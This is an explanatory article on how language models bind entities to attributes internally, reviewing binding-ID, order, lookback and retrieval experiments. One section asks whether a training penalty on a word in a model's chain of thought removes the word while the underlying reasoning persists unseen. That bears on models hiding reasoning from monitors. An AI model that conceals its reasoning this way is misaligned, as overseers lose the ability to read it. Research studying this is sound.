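# How language models bind entities to attributes, and whether the binding survives a change of name

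## What does it mean for a language model to bind an entity to an attribute?

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given text. Many of the tasks people give these models depend on keeping track of who or what a text is about. In the prompt "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam. Who loves jam?", Ann and Ben are entities, meaning people or things that the text mentions. Loving pie and loving jam are attributes, a term that also covers possessions and places. Binding is the model's internal link that records which attribute belongs to which entity in the current text. The example is based on one in *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), which studies how models find the right entity again when a question requires it.

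Knowing which words occurred is not enough to answer. "Ann loves jam, Ben loves pie" contains the same words, but there the answer is Ann. A system that kept only an unordered collection of words, or bag of words, would give both texts the same answer and get one wrong. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give a visual example. If a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple beside a green pear switches on the same four units as a green apple beside a red pear. Some working systems seem to fail in this way. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites studies in which models that handle both images and text, such as CLIP, did not reliably attach attributes to the right object, but it cautions that those studies relied mainly on one kind of measurement.

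The binding problem got its name in psychology and neuroscience. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register features such as colour and orientation separately, and that focused attention then joins the features at one location into an object. Without it, people can join features wrongly and report a combination that was never there. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a related objection to neural networks. They argued that a set of active features cannot separate "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", even if the features mark who loves or hates and who is loved or hated. In response, Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed representing a pair by multiplying every element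 of one vector by every element of the other, written Ann ⊗ pie, and then adding up the results for all pairs. The sum Ann ⊗ pie + Ben ⊗ jam differs from Ann ⊗ jam + Ben ⊗ pie by (Ann − Ben) ⊗ (pie − jam), which is zero only if the two people or the two foods share a vector. Adding the four vectors without multiplying them gives the same total however the people and foods are paired.

### Why the link has to be in the activations

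A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model later receives. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and that text.

A language model can store facts that recur in its training data in its weights. It cannot store the fact that Ben loves jam this way, because the sentence may be new and the next text may well link Ben to the pie instead. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example that requires both kinds of fact. A passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. The model can draw on its weights for the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in the passage, so the model must hold it in its activations.

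They also define the task exactly. A context pairs n entities with n attributes, and a model solves the task if, for each entity, it puts high probability on the answer that matches that entity's attribute. The task requires binding only when there are at least two pairs, because with one pair the only attribute in the context is the right one.

Greff and colleagues doubted that existing networks could do this flexibly, because architecture and weights largely determine how information travels through a network, and both are fixed after training. Today's language models answer questions like the one about jam, so the objection cannot hold for them in its general form. They get around it with attention, a component that uses fixed weights to compute a different route for information in each text.

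### How a transformer processes the sentence

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

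Each layer adds to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term "residual stream" for the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so one vector can carry several pieces of information at once. The activation at "Ben" can encode both that this is a name and that it is the second name in the text. Binding depends on this spare capacity because the link between Ben and jam isn't part of the meaning of the word "Ben".

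At the start, each token's vector describes that token (and, in many designs, its position) and nothing else. Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies a token's activation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) compares this to a database, where a user submits a query, the system finds the entry whose key equals it, and the entry's value comes back. Attention is a softer version. It compares the query with every available key and returns a blend of all the values, in which the best matches count most:

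weight on token i, as seen from token j = softmax over i of (qⱼ · kᵢ / √d)

output at token j = the sum over i of (weight on token i) × vᵢ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head multiplies the output by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at token j. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, and the values determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts of the computation are separable.

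In the jam example, the last token of the question could produce a query that matches a key somewhere in "Ben loves jam", and the value there could supply the name. This is only one possible route, and finding the actual one takes experiments. But the model's design does impose one constraint: the activations at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. When the model computes its activations at "Ben", it has no access to "jam", so it can't store the link there. Either the link first appears at "jam" or later, or the activations at the two tokens contain something that matches. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence for this kind of match, in the form of an abstract tag that they call a binding ID.

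### Tools for looking inside

The only direct sign of binding in a model's output is whether its answers are right, so researchers need ways to examine the model's activations. Most of the evidence comes from three tools.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. For instance, they could collect the activations at "jam" from thousands of such texts and train a probe to predict which person the jam goes with. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations there contain this information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can find.

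Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing that activation. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now predicts Paris instead of Rome, that activation was enough to cause the change in that context. If the prediction stays the same, the relevant information was elsewhere.

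The same procedure suits binding well. "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam" and "Ann loves jam, Ben loves pie" contain the same words but give different answers to "Who loves jam?" If copying one activation from the second text's run into the first changes the answer from Ben to Ann, that activation held either information about who loves what or an answer the model had already worked out from that information.

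The logit lens, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020, translates a middle layer's activations into words. A transformer's last step converts the final layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the lens applies that step to an earlier layer. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens to the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 of a model ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The lens can thus show which words score highly at a layer long before the model produces any of them. It is less promising for studying binding itself. A tag that only marks two things as belonging together corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, so the lens might show both "Ben" and "jam" without showing that they form a pair.

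### What a change of name could affect

Suppose the model has to discuss the person who loves jam without using the name "Ben". It might write "Ann's friend", "the second person" or "B". Each of these is a label, which is a word or phrase that stands for an entity on a given occasion. The entity stays the same when the label changes. Such a change could affect three things, which are useful to distinguish.

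One is the written label, which anyone can check by reading the text.

Another is whatever in the activations encodes the label's meaning. For "Ben", that may be little more than a short name, probably a man's. Other labels convey far more. A lawyer might write "my client" where the police write "the thief". Both phrases refer to the same person, but they have very different associations, and a model's activations may differ as a result.

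A tag links the entity to its attribute and is, in principle, independent of the entity's name. Feng and Steinhardt describe the activation at a name as the sum of a name vector and a tag vector. If they are right, the name vector could change while the tag vector stayed the same. However, they worked with short texts and ordinary names, and nothing in their setup discouraged the model from using a name.

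The name, the trace and the tag may not all disappear together, and the difference can be hard to detect from the model's output. The name might disappear from the output while the trace and the tag remain, in which case a probe for "Ben" would still respond. Or the trace might fade too, leaving only the tag. The probe would then find nothing, although the model would still answer questions about the jam correctly. The model might also drop the old link and build a new one from "B" to jam. Its answers would be just as good as if the old link had survived, so we can't tell from correct answers alone whether the model kept the link or replaced it.

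It also matters why the label changes. In the simplest case, the input uses another label, as in "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam. He bakes on Sundays." The model only has to work out that "he" is Ben, and has not been asked to avoid anything. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) found attention heads in which tokens for the same entity attend to each other, as when "he" attends back to "John". Models therefore have some internal way to connect one label to another.

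A user can also tell the model to avoid a label, for example by asking for an answer that never mentions "Ben". This instruction doesn't change the weights, but it usually has to contain the forbidden word, so it puts "Ben" into the activations.

The third case is a training penalty. A developer might lower the model's reward each time "Ben" appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Unlike an instruction, this training changes the model's weights, which produce every activation. It could therefore alter the trace of the word's meaning, the tag, or the queries and keys that the model uses to find the tag, or it could change only the final choice of words.

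Renaming pressure is an instruction or training penalty that pushes a model to avoid an entity's usual label while the model still has to reason about that entity. The last condition matters because a model that no longer had to reason about Ben could lose track of the jam without doing worse at its task. Input that uses a different label doesn't apply this pressure, but it is a useful comparison because it shows the effect of a new label alone.

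The question is whether a model under pressure to rename an entity still links that entity to its attribute in its activations, and whether it still relies on that link when it answers. Researchers have studied binding under ordinary names in detail, but they have hardly measured it directly under a training penalty. Results from models that are only following an instruction may not carry over, because an instruction does not change the weights that implement binding.

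## How does a model mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives each entity-attribute pair in a text its own tag, called a binding ID, and adds that tag to the activations at both the entity and the attribute. When a question names an entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching tag. Most later studies of binding extend or correct this account.

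The main evidence comes from the capitals task, which uses prompts like the earlier one about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. Each prompt ends with the start of an answer, so the next token should be the name of the capital. Every name, country and capital is a single token, so it is easy to tell which activations belong to each. The researchers sampled 100 contexts and asked about every person in each. Most of the experiments use LLaMA 30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023.

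### The four steps

The proposed mechanism works as follows.

1. The model creates an abstract tag for each pair. The tag doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair, so the tags can simply be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. At the entity's token, the activations encode the entity and its tag.
3. At the attribute's token, the activations encode the attribute and the tag with the same number.
4. To answer a question about an entity, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches the entity's.

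Feng and Steinhardt add that nothing else in those activations affects the answer. In "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam", the activations at "jam" would therefore contain jam and tag 1, but nothing about Ben that the model uses. In a simpler scheme, the model would copy "Ben" straight into the activations at "jam". A model using either scheme would answer ordinary questions correctly, so telling the two apart requires changing the activations.

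### Moving activations between texts and within them

Suppose one text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and another places Carol in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan. The researchers run the model on both texts, then overwrite the activations in every layer at "France" with those at "Italy". They hold the activations at later context tokens fixed so that the change cannot spread through them.

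If the activations at "Italy" contained a copy of Carol's name, nothing in the edited context would connect Alice to Italy. If they contained Italy and tag 0, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Rome and that Bob still lives in Bangkok. LLaMA behaved in the second way. Copying the activations at "Carol" over those at "Alice" had the matching effect: a question about Carol now led to Paris. When the researchers copied both, Carol went with Rome, and a question about Alice gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability, because each part of a pair can be replaced without disturbing the rest. (In practice the token just after a name also carried binding information, so they always moved the two tokens together.)

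This result could also arise if the model matched names to countries by position, because "France" and "Italy" stand at the same place in their texts. The researchers tested this explanation using LLaMA's rotary position embeddings, which supply a token's position when attention compares queries with keys, instead of storing it in the residual stream. They could therefore change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself.

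Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other step by step until they had traded places, and then did the same with the two countries. If the model linked names to countries by position, its answers should have switched completely. Instead, almost nothing changed when the names moved, and the probabilities shifted only a little when the countries did. The country that moved later in the text became more likely regardless of which person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this shift as a bias towards recent text, and their accuracy measure corrects for it by subtracting each attribute's median score across all questions before picking the highest. The correction uses no information about who lives where, so it cannot produce the right answers by itself.

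Position independence rules out the model matching entities to attributes by their tokens' positions when it answers. The model could still have recorded, while reading, that Alice came first and Bob second, and moving the activations afterwards wouldn't erase that record.

### Tags as vectors

The next question is what form a tag takes. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model simply adds it:

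activation at entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f vectors represent the content, such as "Ben" or "jam", and the b vectors are the tags. The two tags in a pair, such as b_E(1) and b_A(1), may point in quite different directions, as long as the model matches them to each other.

No measurement can separate f from b completely. If we add some vector to every f_E and subtract it from every b_E, all the sums stay the same. The difference between two tags does not have this problem:

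Δ_E(k) = b_E(k) − b_E(0)

Δ_A(k) = b_A(k) − b_A(0)

To estimate Δ_E(1), the researchers took the activations at the second entity, subtracted those at the first entity of another text, and averaged the differences over 500 samples. Because the names vary at random, their contributions cancel out, leaving the difference between the tags.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let

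f_E(Ann) = (5, 1, 0) and f_E(Ben) = (2, 4, 0)

b_E(0) = (0, 1, 1) and b_E(1) = (1, 0, 3)

In "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam", the activation at "Ann" is (5, 2, 1) and the activation at "Ben" is (3, 4, 3). Subtracting the first from the second gives (−2, 2, 2), which mixes the difference between the tags with the difference between the names. In a text where Ben comes first, his activation is (2, 5, 1) and Ann's is (6, 1, 3), so the second minus the first is (4, −4, 2). Averaging the two results cancels the difference between the names and leaves the difference between the tags, b_E(1) − b_E(0) = (1, −1, 2).

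We can use this vector to swap the tags in the original text. Adding (1, −1, 2) to Ann's activation gives (6, 1, 3), her activation when she came second. Subtracting it from Ben's gives (2, 5, 1), his activation when he came first. The names are unchanged, but Ann now has tag 1 and Ben has tag 0. The attributes keep their old tags, so the model should answer that Ann loves jam.

The attributes work the same way. If f_A(pie) = (0, 3, 2), f_A(jam) = (3, 0, 1), b_A(0) = (1, 0, 0) and b_A(1) = (0, 2, 1), then Δ_A(1) is (−1, 2, 1). Adding it to the activation at "pie", which is (1, 3, 2), gives (0, 5, 3), which is pie with tag 1. Subtracting it from the activation at "jam", which is (3, 2, 2), gives (4, 0, 1), which is jam with tag 0. Swapping the attribute tags alone should also reverse the answers. Swapping both the entity tags and the attribute tags should restore the original answers, because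 Ann and pie would share tag 1 while Ben and jam would share tag 0.

Feng and Steinhardt made these edits, which they call mean interventions, in the capitals task. The table gives the tags each edit would produce in the example, followed by the measured accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text, so a complete reversal scores 0.

| Edit | Ann | Ben | pie | jam | Accuracy, first / second person | Same edit with random vectors |
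|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 / 1.00 | (no edit) |
| Swap attribute tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Swap entity tags | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Swap both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

The random vectors had the same length as the real difference vectors but pointed in arbitrary directions. They barely affected the answers, so the reversals do not come from damage to the activations. The recovery in the last row is stronger evidence that the model compares the two sets of tags, because two edits that each ruin the answers would otherwise be unlikely to repair them in combination.

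The estimated vectors are also averages over many names, and the same vector reverses the model's answers whichever names a text contains. At least in this setting, the tag is a part of the activation that an experimenter can change without changing the name.

### Near tags and far tags

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether only a few particular vectors work as tags or whether many others would too. They first gave two pairs the same tag, tag 0, which erased the difference between them and reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors to each pair and checked whether accuracy recovered. The new vectors were combinations of Δ(1) and Δ(2), estimated from texts with three pairs. They used the smaller LLaMA 13B to save computation.

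Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new tags were close together and became consistently high when they were far apart. Combinations outside the range of the original tags also worked, including some with negative coefficients. The valid tags therefore seem to form a continuous space, in which the distance between two tags determines how reliably the model distinguishes them.

Feng and Steinhardt guessed that certain attention heads compare tags, since an attention score is a product of two vectors and could measure how close they are. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) give this guess some support in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. Their method computes the average query-key product over many pairs in which a feature matches and over many in which it doesn't, then takes the difference to isolate the part of the comparison that depends on the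 feature. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct, they identified small sets of directions in the queries and keys that encode binding features.

### Other tasks and larger models

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether different tasks share tags by erasing the tags in a capitals task with three people and inserting difference vectors estimated from other tasks. If every task had its own tags, these vectors would be useless. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

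| Source of the tag vectors | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
| Capitals, with all the names listed before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Shapes and their colours | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No vector added | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The texts in the second row have the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Each name and its country no longer have a clause to themselves, so the tag cannot just mark words that occur in the same clause. Results were worst for the biographies, where an attribute is usually a whole sentence from which the model has to infer an occupation, and no single token holds the attribute. In that task, replacing the activations at a name worked as predicted, but replacing those at the first token of a biography did not. The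 additive formula describes short attributes well but may need changing for descriptions spread over many tokens.

The edits also changed answers that required further reasoning. In one variant, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris, and Paris to tan. Before any swap, LLaMA 65B scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. Swapping either set of tags reduced the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28. A full reversal would give about the same scores, because the model already picked the wrong person's colour about a quarter of the time. Swapping both sets brought the scores back to 0.71 and 0.77. In another variant, each statement joined a name, a country and a hobby, and the question gave two of them and asked for the third. The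 swaps reversed the answers almost perfectly whichever one was asked for.

The interventions worked better as models got larger, both in the LLaMA family and in Pythia, a set of open models built for research. The smallest models did not show the mechanism clearly.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a more complicated arrangement in a newer model, Qwen3 32B. They gave it descriptions of eight characters in a row. From the activation at a single full stop, a probe could recover both the current character's trait and the previous character's, along nearly unrelated directions. This doesn't contradict Feng and Steinhardt, whose claim concerns only the information that affects the answer. When asked directly who had a given trait, the model did not use the copy of the previous character's trait, but it did use that copy for other purposes, such as working out who came next in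 the list.

They also tested sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which one word completes two facts. Most models, including some large ones, performed close to chance on questions about such sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, which suggests that newer models can bind entities to attributes in ways that the capitals task would not reveal.

### Direct binding in multiple choice

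Feng and Steinhardt report one task in which their mechanism fails. They gave a model two lettered options, positive and negative, followed by a film review to classify. They put the options first so that the model had to link each letter to its option before it reached the review. LLaMA 30B couldn't do the task in this order, so they used Tulu 13B, a LLaMA model with further training on instructions.

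One version of the prompt assigned C to "Negative" and A to "Positive", and the other reversed the letters. The researchers copied activations from one version into the other, starting at the end of each line and adding more of it each time. Copying the activations at "ative", the last part of "Negative", and at the white space after it was enough to reverse the answers almost completely.

Tags cannot explain this result, because "Negative" is the first option in both versions. With tags, its activations would contain the same content and tag in both, and copying them would change nothing. The activations must instead have contained the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. The model stores the letter and the option together at the option's tokens, and the activations at the letter no longer matter.

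Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied the more usual format, in which the question comes before four options. They trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in place. Just after the last option, the probes could read the right answer's position in the list from the activations, whatever its letter. The letter itself became readable only close to the point where the model writes it. Patching partly supported this account. Replacing the probe's directions changed the answer only at the last token before the letter, so the earlier signal was readable but did not control the output by itself. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and attach the letter later. Direct binding may therefore result from putting the options first, or be specific to one model, rather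 than being a general feature of multiple choice.

The exception matters for renaming because an option letter is a label. If a model uses separate tags, it could in principle stop using a label and keep the link. In direct binding, the label is part of what the model stored, so removing the label's trace from the activations could also remove the link.

### An abstract tag, or a record of order?

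In all of Feng and Steinhardt's texts, the first entity goes with the first attribute and the second with the second. So a tag that means "these two belong together" would give the same results as one that means "first" or "second".

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argued that the tag mainly records order. Each of their texts places seven objects in seven lettered boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ends with a question about what one box contains. They took the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced the boxes.

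Moving an activation along this direction changed the answer. In the example above, Llama first answered that Box Z contained the coffee. One step along the direction changed the answer to the stone, and two steps changed it to the map. Further steps led to later objects in the list, but unevenly. The third step gave the map again, and the fourth skipped the coat and gave the string. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a stretch of the line, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next stretch or jump over it.

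They also separated order from token position by adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, which moves every box to a later position without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

In their most telling control, Dai and colleagues used texts that mentioned the same objects and boxes without saying that any object was in a box, for example by describing a bell and a box as "scattered around". If the direction encoded belonging, the values for an object and a box should no longer have matched. They still matched strongly, only slightly less than before, so the direction records order whether or not the text says that two things are connected. However, the two studies alone don't show that the order direction and b_E(k) are the same, because Dai and colleagues examined only activations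 in the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt edited activations in the context.

A single number for order is also too simple when an entity has several attributes. In a short 2025 version of the study, Dai and colleagues put three objects in each of some boxes. Recovering the places of all the objects from a box's activation took more than 20 directions.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) describes a richer scheme for texts that give each person several attributes through different relations, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, the activation at an attribute encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, so the attributes formed a grid when plotted. Moving an attribute's activation to another cell of the grid lowered the attribute's score as an answer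 to the original question, while changes in random directions had little effect.

The relation's number followed the order in which the text first introduced the relations. This largely held even when later people's attributes came in a different order, so the number is not just a running count of attributes as they appear. It also partly reflects the relation's meaning, since attributes that a text attached through similar relations, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", ended up close together in the grid.

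*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found that three models count facts rather than names. Zhou used sentences in which the order of names differs from the order of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Zhou compared the activation at the end of a question about Carol with the typical activations for second and third facts. It was closer to the typical second fact in 99.2% of such cases in Qwen2.5 7B, and in 96.2% in both Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

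Zhou also averaged the difference between questions about one fact and questions about another, and added the resulting vector to a question about a new text with four facts. Qwen then answered with the fact at the intended place 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%, compared with at most 0.01% for random vectors. Llama's rate is far above chance, but low enough that other kinds of information could also have a large effect on its answers.

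In longer lists, the vectors for later facts lay closer together, and the closer a fact's vector was to its neighbours, the less reliably Zhou could steer the model to that fact. This effect would have been easy to miss in the capitals task, which had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order becomes less reliable for finding the answer in the middle of a long list, where models also use other methods.

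Models seem to learn to use order during training. Zhou examined versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, saved at different stages of training. After 5 billion tokens, the change between two questions depended on which people they named. By 42 billion tokens, it depended on the order of the facts. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that the kind of data also matters. On texts that listed up to eight objects, models trained only on text relied on position in the list, while models also trained on images matched the content itself. A training penalty on certain words is a very different intervention, but these results suggest that the binding mechanism could still change as training continues.

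A record of order is still abstract in the sense that Feng and Steinhardt need, because "second" contains nothing about Ben, not even his name. On either reading, changing the name in an activation could leave the tag unchanged. The two readings differ once the model writes its own text. If it restates the facts under new labels and puts Ben's first, a tag that means only "second" no longer picks out the same fact in the new text. The model would then have to connect the old record to the new one or build the binding again. The experiments on tags and order all used text that the researchers supplied, so they don't show which of these a model would do.

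## How does the model find the right attribute when asked?

A model processes "Ben loves jam" before it reaches the question, so the tags and records of order it stores are useful only if a later step can find them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced that step from the story to the answer and found that it relied on order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that models also use the words themselves in longer lists, where order becomes less reliable.

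### Lookbacks

Each story in the first study has two characters, two containers and two drinks. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one character believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if the character neither filled the container nor saw it filled. Most of the experiments use Llama 3 70B Instruct, which answered about 95% of these questions correctly when neither character could see the other. The researchers patched activations only in stories the model got right, using 80 for each experiment.

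In a lookback, the model makes two copies of one piece of information. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token with the payload, which is the information it will need later. It stores the other copy, the pointer, at a later token. An attention head there turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the query and key match, the head copies the payload to the later token. The terms come from programming, where a pointer holds the address of some data.

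Answering "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" takes two lookbacks:

1. As it reads the story, the model numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks separately, in order of appearance. Carla is character 2, the cup is container 2 and coffee is drink 2.
2. At "coffee", the model stores copies of "character 2" and "container 2". These form the address, and "drink 2" is the payload.
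3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies "character 2" and "container 2" to the last token of the prompt as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back "drink 2".
5. "Drink 2" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the same number at "coffee", and this time attention brings back the word.

The first lookback returns only a place in the order, and the second turns that place into a word. Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching the activation at the last token, a colon, from a second story into the original one. In the second story, Carla came first and her cup contained tea. The model should switch from coffee to tea if the patched activation contained the answer itself, or to beer, the first drink in the original story, if it contained only "drink 1". Beer is not the right answer in either story. Patching at any layer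 from 34 to 52 produced beer, and patching after layer 56 produced tea.

To locate the address, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences in a story, which swapped the drinks' numbers. They patched the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed version into the original. Both versions used the same words, so only the numbers could make a difference. After the patch, a question about coffee led to beer, most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

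The researchers also tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. They swapped the numbers at the characters and containers in the story, which changed the answer only if they also froze the activations at the drinks. Without the freeze, the new numbers reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the swap had little effect on the answer.

Together, these experiments show where each piece of information is as Llama processes the prompt:

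| Layers | Tokens | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their numbers |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The address and the drink's number |
| 34–52 | Last token | The number of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink itself |

The same pattern appeared when a story included a sentence saying that one character could see what the other did. Patching that sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch changed the answer alone, but patching both places at once did. We would expect this if one place held an address and the other held a pointer, since changing only one would break the match.

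Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results. Prakash and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of the same steps on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. But the information lay along different directions in the activations for those stories, so a probe trained on one kind of story might miss the same information in another.

### Three ways to find an answer

These stories had only two or three groups of items, and the questions always asked for the last item in a group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups and asked about items in any position. They distinguish three mechanisms by what information is present at the prompt's last token just before the model retrieves the answer. Suppose "Tim loves tea" is the fourth statement in a list, and the question is "What does Tim love?"

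In positional retrieval, the last token's activation specifies the fourth group, and the model takes the answer from that group. The lookbacks in the drinks stories work this way. In lexical retrieval, the activation specifies "Tim", the name in the question, and the model finds the item bound to it. In reflexive retrieval, the activation points to the answer's own token, "tea", and the model follows that pointer back to the text.

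Reflexive retrieval makes sense for questions like "Who loves tea?", though it seems circular when the answer is "tea", because a model that can point to "tea" has apparently found the answer already. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the activation at "Tim", which comes before "tea", cannot contain anything about tea. Lexical retrieval therefore cannot work, because a query for "tea" would find nothing to match at "Tim", where the answer is.

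The model can solve this by storing a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", where "Tim" is already available. When the question mentions tea, attention copies the pointer from "tea" in the list to that word, and then to the last token, which uses it to find the name.

### One patch, three predictions

In ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which one patch makes each mechanism predict a different answer. The table shows their example, where the "donor" is the text that supplies the patched activation.

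| | Original text | Donor text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the donor text into the run on the original. If that activation specifies a place, the model should answer jam, because Ann is in the second pair in the donor text and jam is in the second pair in the original. If it specifies the word "Ann", the model should answer ale, which is what Ann loves in the original. If it points to "pie", the model should find "pie" in the original, where it belongs to Pete, and answer pie. If the copied activation has no effect, the model should still answer tea.

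The model might also answer "pie" because it had already retrieved that answer in the donor run and the patch carried it over. To rule this out, the researchers changed the donor text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. A patch carrying a retrieved answer would still produce "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to in the original text. Gemma 2 2B did not answer "cod" when they patched at the layer used in the main experiments, but it did when they patched one layer later. The later result shows that the model can name something absent from the text, so the earlier layer must have contained a pointer.

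### Position fades in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, on subjects such as objects in boxes, musicians and their instruments, and entries in a Python dictionary. They ran two tasks on all nine models and the other eight on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B.

With 20 groups, the patched position almost completely determined the answer when it was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. Answers that matched none of the three mostly came from groups close to the patched position, which suggests that the model represented the position only approximately. Probes also easily identified the first and last groups from the activations but often confused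 those in the middle.

A list with more groups also contains more text, so the researchers padded shorter lists with filler until they were as long as the 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups, which explains why position seemed sufficient in the drinks stories.

The model's use of the other two mechanisms depended on where the answer stood in its group. In most tasks, each group had three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". When the answer was the first item, the model supplemented position mainly with reflexive retrieval, as we would expect from the limit on attention. It mainly used lexical retrieval when the answer was the last item, and both mechanisms when it was the middle one.

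Lee and colleagues found that individual attention heads encode order and word identity separately. In prompts with nine objects in nine boxes, order took up two or three dimensions of the queries and keys, while the identity of the object took up nine or ten. The researchers then swapped one or both of these parts between the key at the right box and the key at another box. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps of the same size had almost no effect.

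### How the three combine

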